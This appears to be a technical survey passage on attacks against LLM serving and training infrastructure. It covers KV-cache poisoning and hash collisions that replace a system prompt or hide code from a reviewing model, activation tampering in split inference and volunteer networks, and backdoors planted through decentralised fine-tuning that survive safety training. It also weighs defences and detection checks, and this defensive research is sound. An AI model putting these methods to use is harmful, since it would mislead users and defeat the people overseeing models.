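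In the tests for *HijackKV*, reusing cache entries after a different opening changed the keys by about 50% and the values by about 25%. Random noise of about 20% was enough to change the model's output.

Ana uses gradients on her own copy of the model to choose the tokens in A. In one comparison, a 32-token string chosen this way produced the intended wrong answer every time, while a random string of the same length never did. A plainly worded false statement of about 100 tokens worked 23.5% of the time.

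The main tests covered three open models of about 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, two of them medical. The server took 30% of each prompt's context from the cache. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on average, but this headline figure counts any change to the answer. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of cases. The attack became less reliable under other conditions, which the researchers tested on general-knowledge questions:

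| Condition | Attacker's chosen answer |
|---|---|
| Only 10% of the context comes from the cache | 67% |
| The server recomputes 50% of the reused entries | 39% |
| The server recomputes 80% of the reused entries | About 12% |
| About 1,000 tokens of unrelated text come before the question | 55% |
| Ana prepares A on Llama-3.1-8B, and the service runs Llama-3.3-70B | 37% |

The last row is closest to the clinic's case because Ana can't copy the clinic's private weights. However, the researchers didn't test a public model against its own fine-tuned version. Against Llama-3.3-70B, the attack still changed the answer 75% of the time, so a careless attempt could give Ben a wrong answer that Ana didn't choose.

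The attack could also disrupt programming tools that load shared files of instructions. In tests, planting misleading cache entries for such files corrupted the model's code 95.5% of the time. This takes less control than making the model write a particular malicious program.

The attack in *HijackKV* threatens a service only if the service both reuses text at any position and shares the cache between users, so ordinary prefix reuse in vLLM isn't exposed to it. The paper names LMCache, a commercial platform based on the research system CacheBlend. Others, such as EPIC and KVShare, are research systems. The researchers tested no live service. Before publishing, they shared their results with the founders of a startup that sells this kind of reuse.

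Ana also has to store her entry before anyone else's request stores a correct one for the same text. Popular text is probably in the cache already, and obscure text is unlikely to come up in Ben's prompt, so the attack suits moderately popular documents. Ana could guess from response times whether an entry exists, which the researchers did correctly 81.4% of the time from a single query. But her test queries might add or remove entries.

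The paper argues that filters on text can't stop the attack, because Ben's prompt looks normal. But Ana's prompt also passes through the service, where a filter could check it for strings of meaningless tokens. The two existing defences tested in the paper, RobustKV and CachePrune, both remove entries from the cache. The attack still succeeded 79% of the time when half the cache was removed.

Some newer systems store the cache of a model's past reasoning and reuse it for similar questions. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack on such a system using only its chat interface. The attacker gets the model to produce misleading reasoning followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discards the reasoning but keeps the response's keys and values, which still depend on that reasoning.

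This attack produced the chosen result up to 79% of the time when the attacker knew the victim's exact question, and 16–46% of the time when the system retrieved the entry for a related question. A detector flagged only 1% of the stored responses. But the stored text still contains the attacker's wrong answer, so some of the effect may come from the text itself. The attacker needs permission to add entries to the shared store, and the tested design gives every user that permission.

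### Two texts with one cache key

The argument that exact-prefix matching is safe depends on the server reusing a block only when the text matches, but many engines compare only the cache keys. If an attacker finds two different texts with the same cache key (a collision), the server will use the keys and values computed from one text to answer a prompt that contains the other.

Wu and colleagues found that vLLM, AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Hugging Face's TGI used fast hash functions that weren't designed to prevent deliberate collisions. Using vLLM 0.6.4, they built a malicious block whose cache key matched that of part of a system prompt modelled on the one published for xAI's Grok. In the block, they wrote that a common software package had a new name, so that the model would recommend the attacker's package to programmers. Finding the collision took about 30 minutes on two processor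 cores and cost about $0.05.

To use the collision, the attacker has to know the system prompt and get the malicious block into the cache before the genuine one. A busy service's system prompt is almost always in the cache already. But some chat services include the date in their system prompts, so a new version has to enter the cache every day. An attacker who cached the malicious block first could affect every user of that cache until the date changed.

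Wu and colleagues also used hash collisions to hide malicious code from a model that reviews code. The model used the cached version of a harmless program instead and did not flag a problem. vLLM also computed image hashes from pixel data alone, ignoring width and height, so Wu and colleagues could reshape a photo of a dog until it was unrecognisable without changing its hash. After a moderation system had approved the distorted version, it approved the original photo too.

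According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, Python 3.12 and later gave a fixed, predictable value to one input of the hash in vLLM's prefix cache, which made collisions easier to prepare. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) scores the flaw 2.6 out of 10. This seems low for an attack that could replace a service's system prompt for a day at a cost of a few cents, although the score reflects the need to know the prompt in advance. MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) listed no known exploitation in February 2025 and gives vLLM 0.7.2 as the fix.

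According to Wu and colleagues, vLLM first added an option to mix a random number into the hash, and later an option to use SHA-256, a hash function designed to resist collisions. It also began to include image dimensions in the hash. AIBrix also began mixing in a random number. The other three engines had not adopted a fix when the paper was published, though the developers of LMDeploy and rtp-llm had confirmed the problem.

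### Attacks over the network

vLLM's warning that traffic between machines is insecure by default also covers transfers of the KV cache. Besides an isolated network, its documentation advises operators to block every incoming connection except those to the public API, and to open the cache-transfer ports only to trusted machines. Even a server that runs on one machine may need these firewall rules, because vLLM can use PyTorch's unprotected network connections there too.

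An intruder on an unprotected network could try to alter the cache as it passes between machines. Ganesh and colleagues include this kind of access in their threat model, but their attack changed the topic only when it overwrote every layer. In a model like OPT-13B, a quarter of the cache for 2,048 tokens is about 400 MB, which the intruder would have to replace without a noticeable delay. Entries on a standalone cache server are an easier target because they stay there between requests, and one altered entry can affect several copies of the model.

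Three flaws in vLLM gave network intruders a much more powerful option:

| Flaw | Affected setting | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-29783 | Mooncake used to share the cache between machines | 0.8.0 |
| CVE-2025-32444 | Mooncake integration | 0.8.5 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | PyNcclPipe cache transfer with the older V0 engine | 0.8.5 |

Mooncake is a system for storing and moving KV caches across machines. In both Mooncake flaws, vLLM listened on every network interface and accepted messages in Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. An operator who upgraded to version 0.8.0 because of the first flaw was still exposed to the second. With PyNcclPipe, another way to transfer the cache, operators could specify a private address for the connection, but PyTorch listened on every interface regardless. The fix makes PyTorch listen only on the private address.

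Servers that used neither method were unaffected, and an attacker also needed network access to the open port. A successful attacker could run code on the server, which gives far more control than altering the cache.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | What it helps against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache for each customer | *HijackKV* and collisions between customers | The server processes shared text again for each customer |
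| Secret random number in every cache key | Collisions prepared in advance | Almost no computing, but machines that share a cache must share the number |
| SHA-256 cache keys | Collisions | 100–200 billionths of a second per token |
| Recomputing more of the reused entries | *HijackKV*, in part | Recomputing 80% takes about 3.5 times as much work as recomputing 20% |
| Isolated network | Intruders who alter or exploit traffic between machines | Setup and maintenance |

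Wu and colleagues estimate that if the whole server uses one secret random number, or salt, an attacker would have to spend about $88 million on requests to find a collision. This salt doesn't stop *HijackKV*, because Ana's request and Ben's would both use it. If the operator's gateway gives each customer a different salt, customers' cache keys never match, which has the same effect as separate caches.

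Giving every user a separate cache greatly reduces reuse. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a system that lets users share cached text but isolates prefixes when the sharing looks suspicious. It achieved up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower delay than defences that isolate every user. The system is designed to stop people from learning about other users' prompts through response times, so it might not detect an attempt to plant a misleading entry. An operator could also share only the cache for its own system prompt and keep everything else separate.

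Recomputation is a weak defence against *HijackKV*. The attack still worked about 12% of the time when the server recomputed 80% of the reused entries, which removes most of the benefit of the cache. An attacker can also account for recomputation when choosing the tokens of A, which raised the success rate by up to 19%. The paper also suggests rejecting an entry if recomputation shows that it differs too much from the correct values. Honest reuse also produces large differences, so it would be hard to choose a threshold that blocks attacks without rejecting most legitimate entries.

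A service that needs position-independent reuse can process each shared document by itself, before any user's text, and let users read only the resulting cache entries. Ana's prefix then can't affect the leaflet's entries. This loses some accuracy, because the stored entries don't take Ben's own text into account either.

None of these measures protects the cache from an intruder who can already write to it. A cryptographic tag on each block could reveal an intruder's changes, though it would take some extra computation. Tags wouldn't stop the *HijackKV* attack, because the server computes the misleading block itself and would tag it as genuine.

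## Can activations be altered between a device and the cloud?

Some systems send a model's hidden states to someone else's computer, which runs the next layers and returns the results. Encryption can protect the hidden states in transit, but not from whoever operates that computer.

### Dividing a model between computers

Suppose the clinic wants to rent a GPU in the cloud for split inference, so that it doesn't have to send patients' questions as text. It could use a design that Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested on Mistral 7B, a model with 32 layers:

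1. The clinic's computer turns the question's tokens into vectors, runs the first two layers and sends the resulting hidden states to the cloud.
2. The cloud server runs the next 28 layers and sends back new hidden states.
3. The clinic's computer runs the last two layers and picks the next token.
4. The two machines repeat the process for each new token until the answer is complete.

Each hidden state is 8,192 bytes, the same as in Qwen3-8B, so a 100-token question is about 800 KB. After that, the clinic sends only one hidden state per step, because the server keeps the KV cache for its own layers. Delay matters more than the amount of data sent, and with a round trip of about 78 milliseconds, the network accounted for 64% of the time spent on each token.

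Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, describe a different split, in which the device runs only a small first part of the model, and the server runs the rest and picks the next token. This suits a company that wants to keep most of its model secret.

In a volunteer network, strangers each run a group of consecutive layers and pass the hidden states along. *Petals* (2022) describes such a network, in which people contribute their GPUs and use those of others. According to Cunningham, the network let consumer GPUs run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, at about one step per second.

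| Design | What the user's device runs | Who picks the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Wang's split | The first few layers | The server |
| Cunningham's split | The first two and last two layers | The user's device |
| Volunteer network | Often only the steps before the first layer and after the last | The user's device |

### An interceptor on the network

An attacker who could read and change unprotected traffic could add a vector to each hidden state in transit, as a hook does inside a server. Authenticated encryption prevents this. The sender attaches a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. The attacker can then only delay or block the traffic.

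Cunningham sends the hidden states through an SSH tunnel, a standard encrypted connection. The main reason given is that the rented servers change address and the local machine can't accept incoming connections. The protocol inside the tunnel sends the numbers as raw bytes, so someone who reused it on an open port would lose the tunnel's protection. The clinic also has to check the server's identity when it connects, or an interceptor could pose as the server.

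### A dishonest server

In Fan and Wang's design, the server picks the tokens, so a dishonest server can return any text without altering the activations.

The server in Cunningham's design never handles the prompt or the answer as text, so it can't rewrite either directly. It can still alter the weights or activations in the 28 layers it runs. These include all of the middle layers, and Wang and Shu's attack needed only one fixed vector at one middle layer. The clinic's last two layers would then process the altered hidden states as usual. The dominance argument is therefore weaker here than for an ordinary provider, although retraining the middle layers would probably work as well as a steering vector.

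The claim that activations can be altered between a device and the cloud is an inference from attacks on undivided models. Cunningham notes that a malicious cloud could return corrupted activations to poison the model's output, but does not analyze this attack. The suggested remedies are cryptographic checks on the computation or running the same request through several providers.

### A server that only reads

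Most research on split inference assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to recover the user's text. Fan and Wang explicitly do not allow their server to alter the tokens. Their attack, ActInv, starts with random input vectors and adjusts them until the client's layers would turn them into the hidden states the server received. It then replaces each vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

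At least 99.75% of the tokens that ActInv reconstructed from six Qwen3 models were correct on iCliniq, a set of conversations between patients and doctors. For the Falcon3 family, between 96.8% and 99.2% were correct. The server needs the weights of the client's layers to reconstruct the tokens.

Cunningham's server doesn't have those weights. It learns to guess tokens from about 880 examples of hidden states paired with the tokens that produced them:

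| Layers the client runs before sending | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 44.3% |
| 6 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 34.8% |

The test used only 221 tokens, and results varied by about 10 points between runs, so the difference between four and six layers is not meaningful. Cunningham describes the figures as a lower bound, because an attacker who used the surrounding words as clues would do better. The clinic would also have to fine-tune its own layers and keep them private, since anyone can download the originals.

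Other recent work also focuses on privacy. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (Politis and Pappas, 2026), an attacker who only watches the traffic recovered 94.2% of the tokens from GPT-2, a small older model, split after its sixth layer. The suite treats a server that alters what it returns as a separate role. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations* that hidden states can reveal a user's personal attributes. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) name communication overhead and privacy risk as two concerns about dividing a model between a device and a server, but don't mention altered results.

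Poor privacy also makes tampering more useful to an attacker. A server that can reconstruct the clinic's questions can alter only the answers about painkillers, so the clinic is less likely to catch the tampering in a test.

Encrypting the hidden states would remove this advantage but make inference much slower. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, Li, Zhang and Au (2026) use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. They divide an image classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, among a device, a nearby server and the cloud. Classifying each small picture takes about 17 minutes. Li and colleagues also assume that both servers do the calculation they were given. The encryption hides the data, but a dishonest server could still run a different calculation on it.

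### A dishonest client

The user can also be the attacker, in which case the victim is the company that owns the server's part of the model. In split inference, a client can send hidden states that no text would produce. This gives the user more control than sending prompt embeddings would, because the client can alter the hidden states after its own layers have run, and can do so for every token of the answer.

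*MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024) examines this kind of tampering in a system where the client and server compute together without revealing their data to each other. A malicious client could try to learn the server's weights by sending hidden states that no real tokens would produce. It could also replace the token the model generated with a different one, changing the rest of the answer. The paper's proposed defense is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The client proves that its hidden states came from real tokens and that each new token matches the one the model just generated.

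Swapping tokens is much simpler than steering because it doesn't require computing a vector. A client that wants to avoid a refusal can make the answer begin as though the model had already agreed to help. As with steering plugins, tampering matters mainly when a company relies on refusals to protect a private model. None of the split inference work described here measures how often a dishonest client succeeds.

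A server that knows the client's layers could use a method like ActInv to look for hidden states that no text could produce. If no sequence of tokens comes close to reproducing a hidden state, the client probably made it up. But the server would then be reading the user's text, which split inference is supposed to prevent. ActInv also takes 2,000 optimisation steps per prompt.

### A dishonest volunteer

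Volunteer networks offer the best evidence of active tampering. In *The Blind Spots of Detection*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) divided each of three open models, with 27 to 31 billion parameters, among five workers. One worker kept the correct weights but altered the hidden states it passed on while the network processed the prompt, aiming to make the model stop before answering. The other four followed the rules.

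The alteration was only 0.38% to 0.88% of the size of the hidden states. Untampered results differ by about this much between two types of GPU, because each rounds numbers slightly differently. The table shows the share of tasks the models completed correctly without and with the attack, over 120 attempts at 30 problems of each kind.

| Model | Maths | Programming | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
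| Qwen3.8-27B | 98.3% → 0% | 84.2% → 0% | 80% → 0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.3% → 3.3% | 95% → 0% | 95.8% → 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.5% → 7.5% | 70.8% → 2.5% | 85% → 10% |

About 92% of the attacked answers ended within 30 tokens. Random changes of the same size moved the scores by at most five points, so the damage depended on the direction the attacker chose. The dishonest worker's place in the chain made little difference. In a smaller test on the maths problems, no model got more than 6.67% right with the dishonest worker at any of the five positions. Four existing checks on workers' hidden states mostly failed to identify the dishonest worker, and in 10 of 12 combinations of model and check they never did.

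A volunteer who only wants to break the service could disconnect or send random numbers. The subtler change is useful to someone who wants to stay in the network and keep tampering. It also takes more computing power, because the attacker has to run all the later layers to work out a new change for each prompt. Many people join these networks because they can't run a large model alone, so this attacker would need unusually powerful hardware.

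Shi and colleagues tested for loss of service, not for false or harmful answers. They say the effect of such small changes on a model's real abilities is largely unexplored. They also cite a theoretical result by Zamir that changes within a check's tolerance can, in principle, push a network's output towards any chosen target. They describe an earlier attack, ActivationBackdoor, which steers the model through the hidden states passed between participants, but only under certain conditions. A volunteer who didn't care about detection could probably use a larger steering vector, like those that remove refusals from models that aren't split between participants.

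Many designs for these networks address problems other than tampering. *Towards Distributed Inference of LLMs on a P2P Network* (2026) allows for computers that crash and come back without their KV cache, which is a different failure from returning wrong numbers. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), even the "malicious" participant computes its layers correctly and only records what it receives. *VeriLLM* (2025) guards against tampering by having each worker sign the hidden states it sends and having other participants recompute them, since a dishonest worker can sign wrong numbers.

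### Cheating to save money

*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a network that pays people to answer requests on their own GPUs. These workers have a financial reason to cheat, because running a smaller model or skipping layers saves electricity. At the published prices of BeeNet, an early live version of the network, a worker earns $0.056 per million tokens. Lin and Zhang calculate that electricity costs $0.078 per million tokens if the GPU handles one request at a time, so an honest worker loses money unless the GPU can process many requests together.

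Their remedy is to hold back each worker's recent earnings and confiscate them if an audit finds cheating. Without an entry deposit, cheating on a job doesn't pay if

p · d · E ≥ g

where p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that the audit detects the cheating, E the earnings held back, and g the gain from cheating. *Petals* suggests something similar, with workers pledging points that they have earned.

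This works against people who want to save money, because their g is less than the payment for the job, but it is weak against someone with another motive, such as a drug company's agent who wants to influence answers about painkillers. At BeeNet's prices, a worker that produced 2,000 answers of 500 tokens a day would have only about 39 cents at stake after a week. Lin and Zhang's example requires about 0.32 audits per worker per day, or roughly one answer in 6,000 for this worker. Someone who altered ten answers a day could expect to go more than a year before an audit checked one.

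### Who uses these systems today

Most people buy AI inference from a few companies with large data centres, as Lin and Zhang note, so few users face a dishonest volunteer. They propose starting their network with jobs whose models fit on a single GPU. A worker that runs the whole model is a small inference provider, and no hidden states pass between strangers. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* reports that several companies, including the startup Nesa, are building platforms that do divide models, but this shows commercial interest rather than wide use.

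Splitting inference between a device and the cloud also has limited appeal at present. Cunningham's consumer graphics card ran all of Mistral 7B alone at about 39 tokens per second, compared with 13–17 for the fastest split version. Splitting makes more sense for models too large for the user's machine, but Cunningham only estimated speeds for those. The estimate for a model with 405 billion parameters was 3–5 tokens per second without speed-up techniques.

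The networks' designers advise against using them for work like the clinic's. *Petals* recommends that people with sensitive data use only servers they trust or set up a private network. Lin and Zhang would send a job to an outside worker only if the customer had agreed to let that worker read it. Both rules are meant to protect privacy, but they would also keep the clinic's hidden states away from strangers who might alter them.

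## Can a participant in shared fine-tuning plant behaviour through what it sends?

When several parties train a model together, the activations they send each other affect how its weights are updated. An altered activation can therefore change the finished model, and the change can last after the attacker has left. By contrast, a dishonest server or volunteer who alters hidden states during inference affects only the answers that pass through that machine.

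### How the parties divide the work

Suppose the clinic and several others want to fine-tune one shared chatbot on their patients' questions without showing the questions to anyone. They could use split learning, which divides a model between clients and a server, as split inference does, but also trains it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a three-part version, in which each clinic runs the first and last layers and the server runs the middle ones. One training step works like this:

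1. The clinic runs its text through the divided model, exchanging hidden states with the server as in split inference.
2. The clinic computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the real next tokens.
3. The clinic works backwards through the last layers, updates them, and sends the server a gradient, which here measures how each number in the server's hidden states affects the loss.
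4. The server uses the gradient to update the middle layers and returns a gradient for the hidden states that the clinic sent.
5. The clinic updates the first layers.

In a two-part version, the server also runs the last layers and computes the loss, so it needs the correct outputs, called labels. A language model's labels are its input text shifted by one token, so the clinics would be sending the server the questions they wanted to keep private. The three-part version avoids this but sends twice as much data.

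A simple case shows how an altered activation gets into the weights. Suppose the server multiplies each incoming hidden state h by a weight matrix W. Training changes W to

W − η · g · hᵀ

where g is the gradient for the result in that step and η is a small step size. If a client sends h + δ instead, the new matrix is

W − η · g · hᵀ − η · g · δᵀ

The last term stays in the server's weights. When a later input contains δ, this term pushes the result towards the altered example's label. After many such steps, the model can learn to link δ to that label.

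Decentralised pipeline training divides a model among more parties, as volunteer inference networks do, but the participants also send gradients back. Large projects run several copies of each stage on different text and regularly combine the copies' weight updates.

| Arrangement | Who holds the text | Who holds the labels | Who holds the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part split | Client | Server | Client has the first, server has the rest |
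| Three-part split | Client | Client | Client has the first and last, server has the middle |
| Decentralised pipeline | Whoever runs the first stage | Whoever runs the last stage | Each participant has one stage |

### Clients that send poisoned activations

VILLAIN, a 2023 attack, targets classifiers in a different kind of split learning, where each client holds different information about the same people. One hospital might have scans and another blood tests, while the server holds the diagnoses. Each client sends activations, which researchers in this field call embeddings. The server combines them and trains the remaining layers.

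A malicious client in this arrangement doesn't know the labels. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that the VILLAIN attack first infers which training examples belong to the class the attacker wants. It then adds a trigger to the client's embeddings for those examples, adjusting its size so that it works but is hard to notice. The server's layers learn to associate the trigger with the class. The client can later add the trigger to another person's embedding to get the diagnosis the attacker wants.

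Dou and colleagues tested VILLAIN with one malicious client out of four, which poisoned 1% of the training embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the model put 76% of the triggered images in the attacker's target class and still classified 84% of ordinary images correctly. On three other image sets, the attack succeeded 73% to 92% of the time. With three malicious clients out of eight, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on CIFAR-10.

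The trigger is a vector rather than a mark on a photo, so the attacker must remain a client after training to use it. Other attacks avoid this limit. BadVFL, for example, puts the trigger in the malicious client's raw data.

*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak et al., 2025) also covers clients that mislabel their data. In one CIFAR-10 study, the share of a class's images that the model recognised fell by 12.58% when 10% of clients did this, and by up to 47.31% when half did.

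All these figures come from image classifiers, and earlier surveys of split learning mostly covered small traditional models, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. It is therefore unclear how well the attacks would work on a language model.

In the three-part version, a client that helps to fine-tune a language model holds both the text and the labels. Instead of tampering with activations, it can more simply write training examples in which a trigger word leads to a harmful answer. It would then compute its activations correctly from those examples. Poisoning the activations directly is more useful to a client without the labels, as in VILLAIN.

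### Servers that alter activations or gradients

The server holds most of the layers but not the clients' data. Shabbir and colleagues describe servers that plant backdoors by training a stand-in for the client's layers, manipulating activations, or altering updates. Some of these attacks assume the server knows the design of the client's layers and the kind of data the client holds.

A server could insert a small module that adds a trigger to some of the activations it receives. Training on these activations would change the server's own layers, and the gradients the server returned would change the clients' layers too. Because the server could plant a backdoor in its own layers more directly by editing their weights, the module would be most useful for influencing the clients' layers.

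Feature-space hijacking also works through the returned gradients, but its purpose is to steal data. The server trains one network to turn data similar to the client's into activations, and a second to turn those activations back into data. It trains a third to distinguish the client's activations from its own. The server then uses the third network to compute gradients that push the client's activations to resemble its own, and sends these to the client instead of gradients for the agreed task. Once the activations match closely enough, the server can reconstruct the client's private data with the second network.

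The client can't easily check that a gradient came from the real task, so the server can steer how the client changes its own weights. Shabbir and colleagues report that differential privacy, which adds random noise to training updates, does not by itself stop advanced attacks on split learning.

### A backdoor from one stage of a pipeline

The clearest result for language models comes from Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They attacked the fine-tuning of Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small open chat model, on financial conversations. Four participants each held four of the model's 16 layers, and the attacker held the second group of four. The attacker saw only hidden states and gradients, not the text or the answers.

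The attacker alters its own weights, not the activations. Before the shared training begins, it downloads the same base model and trains a private copy, changing only the four layers it expects to hold. The copy learns to answer harmful requests if the prompt ends with a particular word, and to respond safely otherwise. The attacker then computes

Δ = (weights of the private copy) − (weights of the base model)

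During the shared training, the attacker adds one tenth of the weight difference Δ to its stage every 25 steps, completing the change after 250 steps. The stage's hidden states change only because its weights have changed, so a check that reran the stage with the attacker's current weights would find nothing wrong. An auditor would also have to check how the weights had been updated.

With the trigger word, the finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests in a held-out test set, as judged by Llama Guard 3. The figure was about 20% for a model fine-tuned on the same data without the attack, so ordinary fine-tuning alone weakened refusals a little. The attack hardly affected the loss on the financial conversations, the figure the other participants would probably watch.

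After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The same training removed the backdoor when the attacker had instead added all of Δ at the start. The researchers tested only one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position in the pipeline.

The attacker also has to know the base model and which layers it will hold. The base model is easy to learn, because participants in an open network generally need to see the model to train it. An attacker who doesn't know which layers it will hold could prepare a separate Δ for each possible stage. Unlike VILLAIN's trigger, the trigger word works in the finished model for anyone who knows it, with no further access to the system.

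### Monitoring what passes between stages

In an earlier attack by Lu and colleagues (2024), the malicious participant did alter activations, by reversing the signs of the hidden states it passed on. It also sent random noise back as gradients. This ruins the training, so the other participants can see something is wrong, though not necessarily who caused it.

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Sentinel*, propose a way to find the culprit. They place verifiers, which are machines that the organiser controls, between the stages, and route all activations and gradients through them. Each verifier keeps a running average m of the activations from its stage:

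m_t = β · m_(t−1) + (1 − β) · (average of the workers' activations at step t)

With β = 0.9, the average m changes slowly. The verifier measures how far each worker's new activations are from m in four ways, including the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It flags a worker whose distance is unusual compared with recent normal distances. It bans a worker after five violations, but subtracts one violation for every 100 clean steps in a row. The verifier runs the same checks on gradients.

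In the main tests, 128 workers trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch. They were arranged in 16 stages, with eight workers running copies of each stage. Two of the eight workers at each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the malicious workers were active at once. The table shows seven of the 12 kinds of tampering tested on a dataset of web text. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82. A detection score of 100 means that the check caught every malicious worker without flagging any honest ones.

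| What malicious workers sent | Activations: loss without the check | Activations: detection score | Gradients: loss without the check | Gradients: detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 100 | 3.94 | 100 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 100 | 9.60 | 100 |
| Correct values with reversed signs | 4.11 | 100 | 3.89 | 0 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 94.1 | 10.16 | 100 |
| Correct values plus random noise | 3.89 | 88.0 | 10.81 | 100 |
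| Subtle noise (95% setting) | 7.68 | 100 | 4.17 | 88.4 |
| Subtle noise (99% setting) | 7.68 | 100 | 4.18 | 88.4 |

A loss of 11.76 is about what a model would get by guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3's vocabulary. Seven of the 12 activation attacks raised the loss above 7, compared with four of the 12 gradient attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that altered activations are as threatening as altered gradients, although earlier research on untrustworthy workers focused on gradients. One reason is that activations are much larger than their gradients, so an attacker can make bigger changes. Altered activations also affect every later stage of the forward pass and every stage of the backward pass.

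The check did worse in some larger tests, where 37.5% of the workers were malicious. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model, it caught none of the workers that added random noise to activations. With a model of about 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of the malicious workers. The loss stayed close to normal in both cases. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove, under simplified conditions, that changes too small for the check to flag can move the final model only a limited distance from a good solution.

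That proof gives little assurance against a backdoor because it concerns the average loss, which Ersoy and colleagues' attack barely changed. Dolatabadi and colleagues focus on attacks that disrupt training and leave backdoors to other work. Nobody has tested their check against the Llama backdoor.

The running average is a useful reference only if most of the workers behind it are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues therefore assume that malicious workers don't cooperate and that they make up less than half of the workers in each stage. They later tested the check without the first assumption, with three malicious workers per stage. It kept working when up to 60% of the malicious workers acted together, but above that it increasingly flagged honest workers.

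An organiser would have to assign workers to stages at random to keep attackers from gathering at one stage. Dolatabadi and colleagues show that every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of malicious workers b satisfies

b ≤ d·p/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of copies of each. For their own 8 by 16 mesh and 99% certainty, the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. With 100 copies of each stage, it would allow 492 malicious workers out of 1,600.

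The small mesh is a weakness. The tests placed exactly two malicious workers at each stage. If 32 malicious workers had been spread at random among the 128 places, each stage would have had about a one in nine chance of getting four or more, and at least one stage probably would have.

The method also needs a trusted organiser, who runs the verifiers, the first and last layers, and an initial period of training with honest workers only. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that a verifier costs only about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU. Having a second worker repeat each calculation instead would catch every attack they tested but halve the training speed.

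### Three defences for split learning

Dou and colleagues' defence, SecureSplit, runs on the server. It compresses the embeddings to two dimensions and then expands them in a way that exaggerates small differences. The server finds the median of the results and draws a boundary around it that includes at least half of the examples. It widens the boundary more if the embeddings are close together, and discards everything outside it.

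On CIFAR-10, SecureSplit reduced the success rate of the VILLAIN attack from 76% to 6% without lowering accuracy. Across five attacks and four image datasets, the success rate with SecureSplit was at most 9%. The method assumes that most training examples are clean, and in the tests at most 10% were poisoned.

*ProtoGuard-SL* (Shui, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels that the server holds in this kind of split learning. The server computes a typical embedding for each class and measures how similar each example is to all of these embeddings. It then removes the examples whose pattern of similarities is most unusual for their class. Attack success fell from about 90% to between 3% and 8% on two image sets and a table of bank customers.

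These results depend heavily on how much data the server discards. ProtoGuard-SL ranks the examples in each class, and its default setting keeps only about half of them, even when there is no attack. At a setting that removes about 30%, VILLAIN still succeeded 68% of the time, although the attacker had poisoned only 5% of the examples. Many poisoned examples therefore looked more normal than many clean ones. Removing about 90% cut the model's accuracy from 83% to 57%.

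*ZORRO* (Sheybani, Pegoraro et al., 2025) addresses the three-part version when clients train in turn and pass their layers to the next client. Each client scores four updates, its own and the three it received, by how strongly each changed the broad patterns in the weights. It drops the highest-scoring update and recommends the lowest-scoring one as the next starting point. It also gives the server and the next client a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules.

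A malicious client has to score its own poisoned update honestly or fail the proof. Sheybani and colleagues report attack success below 6%, with less than ten seconds of extra work for clients that hold a million parameters. The scores cover only the clients' layers, so they wouldn't directly measure changes a client caused in the server's layers.

| Defence | Who runs it | What it checks | What it needs |
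|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | Server | Embeddings | Mostly clean training examples |
| ProtoGuard-SL | Server | Embeddings, class by class | Labels, and mostly clean examples in each class |
| ZORRO | Clients, with a proof | Updates to the clients' layers | At least one clean model to start from |

The attack success rates don't show which defence is best, because the test conditions differ. Against an older defence, VFLIP, VILLAIN had a 17% success rate on CIFAR-10 in Dou and colleagues' tests and 35% in Shui and colleagues' tests. ZORRO also deals with a different arrangement, although Dou and colleagues adapted SecureSplit to clients that train in turn.

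None of the three papers tests a large language model in its main experiments, which use image classifiers and, for ProtoGuard-SL, also the bank table. For a language model, ProtoGuard-SL would need a typical embedding for every possible next token, instead of for ten kinds of photo. ZORRO's proofs would have to cover far more weights, since a single layer of Llama-3.2 1B has about 60 million parameters.

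### Who would train a model this way?

Split learning is meant for organisations with private data and too little computing power, such as hospitals and smaller companies. Participants would usually know each other and could sign contracts, so a hospital that poisoned the model would risk its reputation. Sheybani and colleagues worry more about anonymous clients such as mobile devices, whose owners have less to lose.

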